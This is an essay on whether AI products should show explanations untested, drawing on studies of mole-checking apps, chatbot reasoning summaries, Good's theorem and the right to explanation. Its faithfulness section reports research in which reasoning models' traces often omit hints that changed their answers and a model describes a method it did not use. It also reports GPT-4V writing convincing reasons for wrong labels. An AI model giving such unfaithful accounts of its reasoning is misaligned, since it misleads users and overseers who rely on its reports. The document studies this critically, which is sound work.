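# Does having an explanation of a model's output justify showing it to users untested?

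## What explanations users see, and how seldom their effects are tested

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Products now use its methods. A bank's scoring software lists the factors behind a refusal, a medical imaging tool colours part of a scan, and a chatbot prints a short account of how it reached its answer. An explanation is anything that a product shows with an output and offers as the reason for it. Developers can now easily produce one for almost any output, but it may make users' decisions better or worse. People disagree about whether having an explanation is reason enough to show it, or whether developers must first test how it affects those decisions.

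A phone app for checking moles illustrates the dispute. The user photographs a mole, and the app classifies it as a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. Similar apps are already in use. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* lists SkinVision and Miiskin among the common ones and cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. The user therefore has to decide how much to trust the answer and whether to see a doctor. The developer could add a few lines below the answer giving reasons for it.

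Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran an online experiment in which 623 people without medical training sorted 12 photographs each into melanoma and nevus, with help from an image classifier. Some participants saw only the classifier's label and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar cases or a written explanation. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, which can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's label, and told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person in brief bullet points, using the standard melanoma checklist (asymmetry, border, colour and so on).

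GPT-4V also followed this instruction when the label was wrong. When the classifier labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a textbook sign of melanoma, so the sentence fits the label well. But GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so it had no way to determine whether asymmetry affected the classifier's output.

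### The main kinds of explanation

A factor list names the inputs that counted most towards an output, often with a weight for each. A lender's software might give a short credit history and two missed payments as the main reasons for refusing a loan. The weights can be read directly from a simple scoring formula, but for a complex model the software has to estimate them, for instance by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes.

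The counterpart for images is a heat map, which overlays colour on the regions that contributed most. Xu and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a common technique that measures how strongly the score for the chosen label depends on each region of the image, as represented in a late layer of the network. A user of the mole app might see red along the lower edge of the mole, but would have to work out alone what about that edge mattered. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and Grad-CAM in seven of those 17.

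A product can also show similar cases. Xu and colleagues had the classifier turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then retrieved the training images whose numbers were closest to those of the new mole. Participants saw three such images, two with the same skin tone as the patient and one with the opposite tone. All three carried the label that the classifier had just given the new mole, so a nevus that it mistook for a melanoma appeared beside three pictures of melanomas.

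Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had your income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan". Software finds them by searching for small changes that reverse the result. There are usually many (the bank might also have approved a smaller loan), so the developer needs a rule for choosing which to show. A loan applicant can act on a counterfactual more easily than on a list of weights, if the applicant can make the change it describes.

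A written rationale is a reason in prose that a language model writes after the output exists. That model may be the one that produced the output or, as in the mole experiment, a different one. Most rationales argue for the output. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also tried a two-sided form, in which one language model gave arguments for and against another model's answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

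A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, whereas a rationale comes afterward. In the trace, the model may try an approach, check a result and start again. Because the model has this text as input when it produces its answer, the trace is a more plausible reason for the answer than a later rationale. This is still open to doubt, and Palod and colleagues cite warnings against reading traces as a record of the model's internal computation.

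### What the leading chatbots show now

Users of the leading chatbots seldom see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what seems to be a summary instead, and the companies' documentation confirms this.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text of a model's thinking. Developers can get a summary instead, written by a different model from the one that answers the question. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, they receive the summary only if they ask for it. In the Claude app, an expandable "Thinking" section above the answer summarizes the thought process, and Anthropic recommends it to users as an aid to verification.

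Anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read their raw reasoning traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show these traces to users, since they may contain harmful content or the developer's private instructions. It recommends the approach used in ChatGPT, where a summarizer model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful material. Google gives developers who use its Gemini models an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary. According to Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, the summary can be empty, for example when the model has done little reasoning.

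A chatbot user therefore reads a summary that may not match the trace, which in turn may not match what went on inside the model. The mole app's written reason has even less basis, because GPT-4V had only a picture and a label, while a summarizer at least has the trace to work from.

### Terms for the explanation, the people and the decision

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to its reader. It can be one without being the other. The sentence about the two halves of the mole was plausible, but could have been faithful only by luck. A heat map that highlights a ruler a doctor has laid next to the mole would look absurd, but it could be faithful, and a user who saw it would have good reason to doubt the classifier. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they can rarely judge whether it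 is faithful, because they have nothing to compare it with.

The user is the person who uses the output to make a decision, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. With the mole app, they are the same person. With a loan, the user is usually the loan officer and the decision subject is the applicant. The officer needs to know whether to follow the score, while the applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan and what would change that decision. An explanation that works well for one of them may be of little use to the other.

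Reliance means following the AI's advice in a decision. Trust is an attitude, so a study that measures trust has not measured that behaviour. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of apps much like the one described above, measured patients' trust in the advice and their intention to follow it. Patients may act differently when they have a real mole.

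Reliance is good or bad depending on the advice. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the app flags a melanoma and the user sees a doctor | Underreliance: the app flags a melanoma and the user ignores it |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the app calls a melanoma harmless and the user leaves it alone | Appropriate rejection: the app calls a melanoma harmless and the user sees a doctor anyway |

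An explanation can change where cases fall in this table in two ways. It can make people more willing to accept advice in general, which shifts cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Or it can improve their discernment, which is how well they tell right advice from wrong, regardless of how readily they accept advice overall. A simple accuracy score may not separate the two effects. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, every participant received ten correct labels and two incorrect ones. If a participant followed seven of the correct labels and one of the incorrect ones, they would classify eight of the 12 moles correctly. With a persuasive explanation, the same person might follow nine of the correct labels and both incorrect ones. Their score would rise to nine, although they would now catch neither of the classifier's mistakes. Xu and colleagues did find that written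 reasons made lay people defer more to the classifier, whether it was right or wrong.

### Where the demand for testing comes from

Calls for researchers to test explanations on people predate today's chatbots. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote the standard version in 2017, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers tended to rely on knowing interpretability when they saw it, without an agreed way to measure it, and they sorted the possible evaluations by how close each comes to actual use.

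Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. For the mole app, people with moles would decide whether to see a doctor. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. The experiment by Xu and colleagues is of this kind. Its participants judged strangers' moles from photographs, with no information about the patient, and the researchers concede that choosing between melanoma and nevus may not reflect how lay people decide that a mole needs attention. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as the length of a rule or the depth of a decision tree.

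Both the cost of evaluation and the strength of its evidence fall steeply along this scale. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most suitable once experiments with people had validated the type of explanation. For example, a short rule is a sensible target if someone has already found that short rules help. They also allowed evaluation without people for methods at an early stage and where experiments on people would be unethical.

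### How often anyone tests

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, measured how often researchers test explainable AI methods with people. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications. A search of titles and abstracts for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" returned 18,254 papers and preprints. A narrower search kept the 253 that also had a word like "human" or "user" directly before, or within a word of, one like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people then scored each of these by hand on whether the researchers had run any experiment with people to test their method.

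Human evaluations appeared in 128 of the original 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Another 109 had none, though their wording suggested otherwise, and 16 were off topic. Some authors in the group of 109 said their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Others had only trained a model on data from people or compared its output with human labels. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, that the team had expected something like 30% or 40%.

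The figure of 128 is best read as a minimum. The narrower search did not include the terms "study", "participants" or "survey", so it would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants" but used none of the listed phrases. "User study" is a very common name for this kind of work, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers to see how many the search had missed. The larger number is also flawed, because it includes some work in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries and no ordinary user is involved. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

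Other counts suggest the error could be larger than that. A 2023 survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues themselves cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. The share depends on which papers one counts, and "fewer than 1%" is probably too low. But even if one paper in five reports a test with users, most of the field's methods remain untested on the people they are for. These counts also cover only publications, and companies may test their products without publishing the results.

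Including some human evaluation is a low standard. Of the 128 papers that met it, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to stand in for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Suh and colleagues found that many of the papers only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was plainly defective. These answers don't show whether anyone made a better decision, so fewer than 128 papers can have tested an explanation's effect on decisions.

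Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the quality of this work on a larger scale, analysing 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies. That is nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues had found, which is further evidence that the narrower search missed many such papers. Most of the studies are hard to reproduce and do not discuss their own limitations, and most lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. The natural baseline is an advice-only group, which sees the AI's output without an explanation. Without this group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. A placebo explanation is text or graphics that look like an explanation but carry no useful information. If participants respond the same way to the placebo and the real explanation, the content of the real one did not cause their response.

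Pičulin and colleagues also found that the participants and settings in most of these studies are not much like the users and circumstances the explanations are meant for. They add that the field relies too heavily on functional evaluation, which involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim had thought this kind of evaluation most suitable where experiments with people had already been done.

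## Does having an explanation justify showing it?

Written out in steps, the case for showing an explanation without testing it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer can produce an explanation of the output.
2. The explanation is faithful.
3. True and relevant information cannot make a decision worse on average.
4. So the developer can show the explanation without first testing its effect on decisions.

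The argument is stronger than it may look, because its claim about information rests on a mathematical theorem. If developers could rely on all three premises, they would have little reason to test the explanation. The problem is how well the premises fit the explanations that products actually show and the people who read them.

Developers can produce explanations, and the mole app could offer one even for a wrong label. Developers also have many methods to choose from. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Most had used feature attribution, the family of methods behind factor lists and heat maps, and together they named 16 techniques for it. About 53% said they had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented,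 and 29% because rigorous research backed it. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can rarely look up the true cause of a model's output, so they usually test reasoning traces by planting one. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint. The researchers count how many of the traces for switched answers do so.

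Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers a broad range of exam subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign of faithfulness.

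Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The written hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces behind those answers mentioned the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted it. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

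These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as a mention and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so a single figure for how faithful reasoning traces are would be misleading. But even at the higher rate, 1,791 traces gave no sign of what had changed the answer.

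Young also compared the traces with the final answers, a comparison that matters more for products. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and the prompt asked only for a choice of option, so there was little reason for the answers to mention hints. Still, users of the leading chatbots read the answer and perhaps a summary, so they may never see a cause that the trace records.

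Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. They think the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces flagged by the hint test were faithful by other measures. When models could use more computing power at answer time, they mentioned the hint in up to 90% of cases in some settings. The study also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the written steps, even if the trace never mentions it.

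This is a good reason not to call every such trace a fabrication, but the distinction helps the user less. Someone deciding whether to follow an answer needs to know that it came from a stray remark in the prompt, and they can't learn that from an incomplete trace any more than from a false one.

### Why a convincing reason can miss the cause

A language model writes a rationale by producing text that fits the text it already has. Given a question and an answer, it can draw on what it has learned about how people argue for such answers, and it needs no record of how the answer came about. For example, Palod and colleagues gave a model a problem and a "predicted answer" and told it to explain why that answer was correct. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers deliberately produced after-the-fact reasoning by giving a model the answer and asking for "clear,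 convincing" steps that led to it.

A model's explanation of its own answer can also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process in the model worked like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while others did some of the calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the right sum, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Barez and colleagues think the mismatch is hard to avoid, because these models compute along many paths at once and a written account follows only one.

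*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning traces by how the prompt affects the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the trace, whereas in unfaithful reasoning it can affect the answer directly, even if the trace looks sensible. One way to check is to delete or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues cite a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers had removed the step "144 = 12 × 12". On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing the steps down, so the trace is more likely to be part of what causes the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this, and discuss the suggestion that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

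Planted hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program in which a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returned a random value from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

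Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. None of them helped. The tools' output usually included both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect. A developer who distrusts the model's own account therefore can't assume that reading its internals would serve users better. When the researchers ran their method on reasoning models, they again found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict from the visible trace.

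According to the same work, editing the prompt and running the model again can establish what caused a behaviour, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. So a developer can sometimes show by experiment that an explanation of a given behaviour is faithful. But the premise that explanations are faithful is false as a general presumption about the reasons that products display.

Even if the developer has done that work, a faithful explanation describes only the model, which may be wrong about the world. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about traces, which can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. An unfaithful explanation, meanwhile, may help. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases and then justifies it from textbook knowledge, which a doctor can check. They worry that such a justification could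 also hide systematic errors. Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't settle whether it helps, so the argument needs its premise about information.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should guide our actions better than one based on less, if both calculations are correct. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes an earlier, unpublished proof by Frank Ramsey and a related argument that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931.

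Good proved that a rational person's expected utility from making a free observation before choosing is at least as high as from choosing straight away. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mole app has called 100 moles harmless and 10 of them are melanomas. Seeing a doctor does the user one unit of harm, in time and worry, and leaving a melanoma alone does 20. The app can show a faithful heat map, which highlights either the mole or something beside it, such as a ruler. The classifier is wrong more often when it has relied on something beside the mole.

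| Heat map highlights | Harmless moles | Melanomas | Cost if all see a doctor | Cost if all stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mole | 72 | 2 | 74 | 40 |
| Something beside it | 18 | 8 | 26 | 160 |
| All cases | 90 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

Without the heat map, the user can't tell the cases apart, so they have to treat them all alike. Seeing a doctor every time costs 100, which is less than always staying at home would cost. With the heat map, the user can stay at home when it highlights the mole, which costs 40, and see a doctor otherwise, which costs 26. This reduces the total cost to 66.

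The general proof follows the same steps. A user with the heat map could always ignore it and see a doctor in both rows, which would cost 74 plus 26, the same 100 as before. Choosing the cheaper action in each row can only match that total or improve on it. In symbols, let V(a, s) be the total value of taking action a in the cases where the signal is s. Then

Σₛ maxₐ V(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ V(a, s).

The left side is the total result when the user picks the best action for each signal, and the right side is the total when the user picks one action for all the signals. The left side is larger only if no single action is best for every signal, so an explanation that could never change a decision has no value in this calculation. The guarantee also applies only to the average result. In the example, two users with a melanoma stay at home after seeing a reassuring heat map.

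### Which conditions users break

Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Making the observation must not take money or time, or mean giving up other opportunities, and it must not affect the events on which the choice depends. The person must also update as a Bayesian, revising each belief by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, and must know in advance that they will. To update this way, they need a sound idea of how the signal arises, including how often each signal accompanies each state of the world.

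Explanations always take some attention. In the example, the heat map saves 34 units over 100 moles, so it stops being worthwhile once studying it for each mole takes more effort than about a third of a doctor's visit. Few heat maps would be that tiring. For small, frequent decisions, though, an explanation can easily take more effort than it saves, since reading why a program changed a comma may take longer than judging the comma.

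Understanding how the signal arises is a much harder condition to meet. Suppose a user takes the presence of any heat map as evidence that the app has examined the mole carefully. This person now stays at home in all 100 cases, for a total loss of 200. Showing the heat maps has doubled the loss, even though every one was faithful and relevant. Ahmed and Salow point to work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who found that Good's theorem can fail when people take signals at face value, and also through forgetfulness, wishful thinking or stubbornness. A rationale that appears with right and wrong labels alike encourages users to take it at face value.

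Even expert users misread accurate signals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners forecasts of how much care a ward would need, with bands marking the range in which demand should fall 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted the bands, which also made them less confident in their decisions. The bands showed uncertainty and didn't explain the forecast, but they were arguably simpler than many explanations that products show.

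Readers are especially poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain of AI reasoning about whether someone's conduct was acceptable, and asked them whether it contained an error. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 69% of readers said yes, and when they had inserted an invented detail, 66% did. When they had removed an important step, only 39% said yes, compared with about 16% when the reasoning had no error. Confident wording made readers less likely to notice errors. The unfaithful traces in the hint experiments similarly omit the hint that changed the answer. Ordinary users are also worse placed to notice the omission, because nobody has asked them to look for a mistake.

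A user can understand a signal and still give it the wrong weight. For example, a weaker heat map highlights the mole in 63 of the 90 harmless cases and 5 of the 10 melanomas. When it does, the risk of melanoma falls from 10% to about 7%. Given the costs in the example, seeing a doctor is worthwhile above 5%, so an ideal user would still go every time, at a total cost of 100. A user who correctly reads the highlighting as a good sign but overrates it would stay at home in those 68 cases. That user would miss five melanomas and make 32 visits to the doctor, at a total cost of 132.

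Economists have asked how far the guarantee holds when people update their beliefs imperfectly. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) considers people who act on distorted beliefs and uses the correct beliefs to value their choices. It concludes that more information is reliably better only under updating rules that are essentially Bayesian. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that information can still have positive value for someone who distorts it, but only from that person's own perspective. A user may therefore sincerely report that an explanation helped when it made their decisions worse.

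Even a perfect Bayesian may be misled by a signal that is hard to make out. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 positions, no markings and a single hand. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring values. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd". Someone offered a bet on each side, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, would look and then reliably buy the losing one. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. If it does, a blurred patch of colour on a photograph might cause the same problem.

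The theorem also assumes that looking at information doesn't change the world. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee fails in strategic settings, where a person's actions can change how likely different states of the world are. This could plausibly happen in lending. If a bank tells applicants that having several accounts counts in their favour, they may open more, and the number of accounts will then be a weaker predictor of who repays.

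### Reasons with nothing in them

People sometimes react to an explanation that contains no information, though an ideal reader would ignore it. In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment on 120 people about to use a photocopier in a university library. An experimenter asked to go first, giving some people no reason, others a real reason (being in a rush), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason, and 93% when given the empty one.

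Retellings often leave out the result for larger favours. When the experimenter had more pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference, and 24% of people agreed with or without it. The real reason raised agreement to 42%. People seem to have listened to the content of the reason once the favour mattered to them. The groups were small, with 15 to 25 people each, and letting a stranger go first is a courtesy, which is quite different from judging advice. The experiment does show that the form of a reason can be enough to change behaviour, at least when little is at stake.

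Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in software in 2019, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people in three groups used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. The placebo and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and how much people trust a system doesn't show how much they rely on it.

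Merely believing that an AI is helping can affect people. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles, some of them wrongly believing that an adaptive AI was supporting them. The belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and the effect outlasted the task. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), researchers told participants to expect poor performance from a fake AI, but the participants still worked faster and did better. Neither experiment tested explanations, but the second gives some reason to doubt that a warning printed under an explanation could cancel the explanation's influence.

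### What can be said for showing it anyway

The argument from premises fails as a general justification for showing users untested explanations, because products often show unfaithful explanations and users often violate the conditions of Good's theorem. Defenders of showing explanations have other arguments, some of them good.

One objection is that withholding an explanation is also an untested choice. A mole app that shows only a label affects decisions too, and perhaps nobody has tested that version either. This is correct, and it means we can't presume that withholding is safe, but it gives us no reason to presume that showing is better. In the example, a user who reads the heat map correctly lowers the harm from 100 to 66, while a user who takes it at face value raises it to 200. If every user does one or the other, showing the map increases harm on average unless about three in four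 read it correctly. The developer can't work out that proportion by studying the heat map, so the objection supports testing both versions on people.

Users also ask for reasons, and many would resent a product that refused to give any. A company may even owe some people a reason, whether or not it affects anyone's decision, as a bank might owe one to an applicant it has turned down. The wish to understand still counts for something where nobody is owed a reason. But people who ask "why?" presumably want the actual reason, so their wish doesn't support showing them a rationale that a second model has made up. Liking an explanation also doesn't mean deciding better with it. The nurses and planners in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues generally viewed explanations of the AI's advice favourably, but the explanations had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice.

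Testing takes time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers may avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, and only about 12% of the practitioners in their survey had run one. Delaying an explanation to test it can also deprive users of something useful. Good's theorem doesn't support testing here, because it covers only free evidence. A developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm that a test might prevent.

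That cost varies widely. Park and colleagues paid online workers $12 to $15 an hour, and each of the 800 saw a single example. If each had needed ten minutes, the wages would have come to $2,000 at most. A study with dermatologists would cost far more, and so would repeating a study for every product update. Cost is therefore a sound objection to requiring a full trial of every explanation, but it hardly justifies a company with millions of users never running even a small one.

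For many products, the stakes are low and the decision is easy to reverse. If a music service recommends a song "because you listened to" some band and that reason is false or misleading, the listener risks wasting a few minutes, and can tell almost at once and skip the song. Requiring a controlled experiment before showing such an explanation would be unreasonable. This reasoning doesn't apply where feedback is slow. For example, someone who wrongly leaves a mole alone may not find out for months. The reasoning is also hard to apply to a general chatbot, which shows the same kind of summary above a film suggestion as above an answer about a drug dose.

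Another objection, a moral one, is that a developer who withholds true information because users might misuse it treats adults as unable to manage their own affairs. This charge of paternalism is strongest when the information is true, the user has asked for it and only the user bears the consequences, all of which might hold for a faithful heat map in the mole app. It is weaker when someone else bears them, as when a loan officer misreads a factor list and an applicant goes without a loan. It has almost no force when the explanation is unfaithful, since withholding a made-up reason deprives nobody of knowledge about the model. The objection is to withholding an explanation, and finding out how people use it first doesn't stop anyone from having it later.

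An explanation needs a test if nobody yet knows its effect on decisions and the effect is worth knowing. Whether the developer must withhold it until then is a separate judgement, which depends on how bad a mistake would be, how soon the user would notice it and who would be harmed. The music service can show its reasons and learn from what listeners do. The developer of a writing assistant could test its reasons by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its users. The developer of the mole app should test its written rationale before showing it, because the rationale supports a verdict of "harmless" even when the verdict is wrong, and a user whom it wrongly persuades may see a doctor only after the cancer has spread.

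## When people are owed an explanation whatever its effect

Testing whether an explanation improves decisions makes sense if the explanation is meant to improve them. A bank's letter to a rejected applicant can't improve a decision the bank has already made. If the bank still owes the applicant a reason, a disappointing test result can't justify sending nothing.

### The argument from self-advocacy

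In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions do owe people such reasons. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that are tolerable for everyone affected.

The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, meaning people's ability to look after their own interests when they deal with an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, adapting one's behaviour to them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. She thinks it matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. For instance, a punishment isn't legitimate if people couldn't find out what would get them punished. Complicated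 rules and opaque algorithms both threaten this interest.

She then argues that an explanation protects people better than evidence alone that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for. All of them required a personality test, and he was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of the score. To contest the rejection, they would need to know what rule the employer had applied and why it thought the rule appropriate.

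The remaining condition is cost. Few applicants could use a full account of a complex model, and writing a personal account for each applicant would be very expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions instead owe people a simplified account of the rules and free experts to help them use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. Her example is an Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

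Few explanations in AI products are owed to people whatever their effect. Vredenburgh defends a right to the institution's rules and the reasons for them, whereas a heat map describes how a model handled one image. The right she defends doesn't cover low-stakes decisions. It also requires explanations to be true and intelligible, because a false one leads people to change the wrong thing or contest the wrong point. So the applicant's right doesn't depend on whether the explanation improves the bank's decisions, but the explanation serves its purpose only if the applicant can use it, which the bank can test.

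### Objections to a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider such a right superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing what its defenders want, depending on the version. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Statistics on a lender's refusals, for example, can reveal discrimination that no applicant could detect from a single refusal letter. Vredenburgh acknowledges that US discrimination law works this way, requiring employers to justify a hiring practice once the statistics look suspicious.

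Cordasco and Véliz object that a right to an explanation would make decisions worse. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is reliable and they can check it independently. When decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, requiring such explanations conflicts with accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right by itself, though legality, fairness or trust can still justify a duty to explain. Their objection is weaker for a lender that sets its criteria before anyone applies.

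Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from an explanation. Vredenburgh concedes that a simplified account of a very complex model may be inaccurate enough to mislead. But she argues that when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, the institution shouldn't use a system that leaves them unable to understand how to follow the rules. If she is right, an institution that can't explain such a decision has a reason to change how it decides.

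In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl place the duty earlier. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that relying on an opaque system can violate this duty. On this view, a loan officer would need to understand an applicant's score before making the decision. A clear letter afterward wouldn't make up for not knowing whether the score was based on anything relevant.

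### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

Doctors often use treatments whose effects they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs work gives doctors good reason to prescribe them. But acting on a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until trials showed that less drastic operations were as effective.

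The philosopher Alex London argues from such cases that doctors who don't know the underlying causes shouldn't accept a less accurate AI system to get an explainable one. Buijsman (2026) writes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that London worries patients would suffer missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

Buijsman replies that a system can be more accurate than the decisions people make with it. He cites an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. He expects good explanations to help people rely on such systems appropriately, but concedes that the common explanation techniques have brought little or no improvement in experiments.

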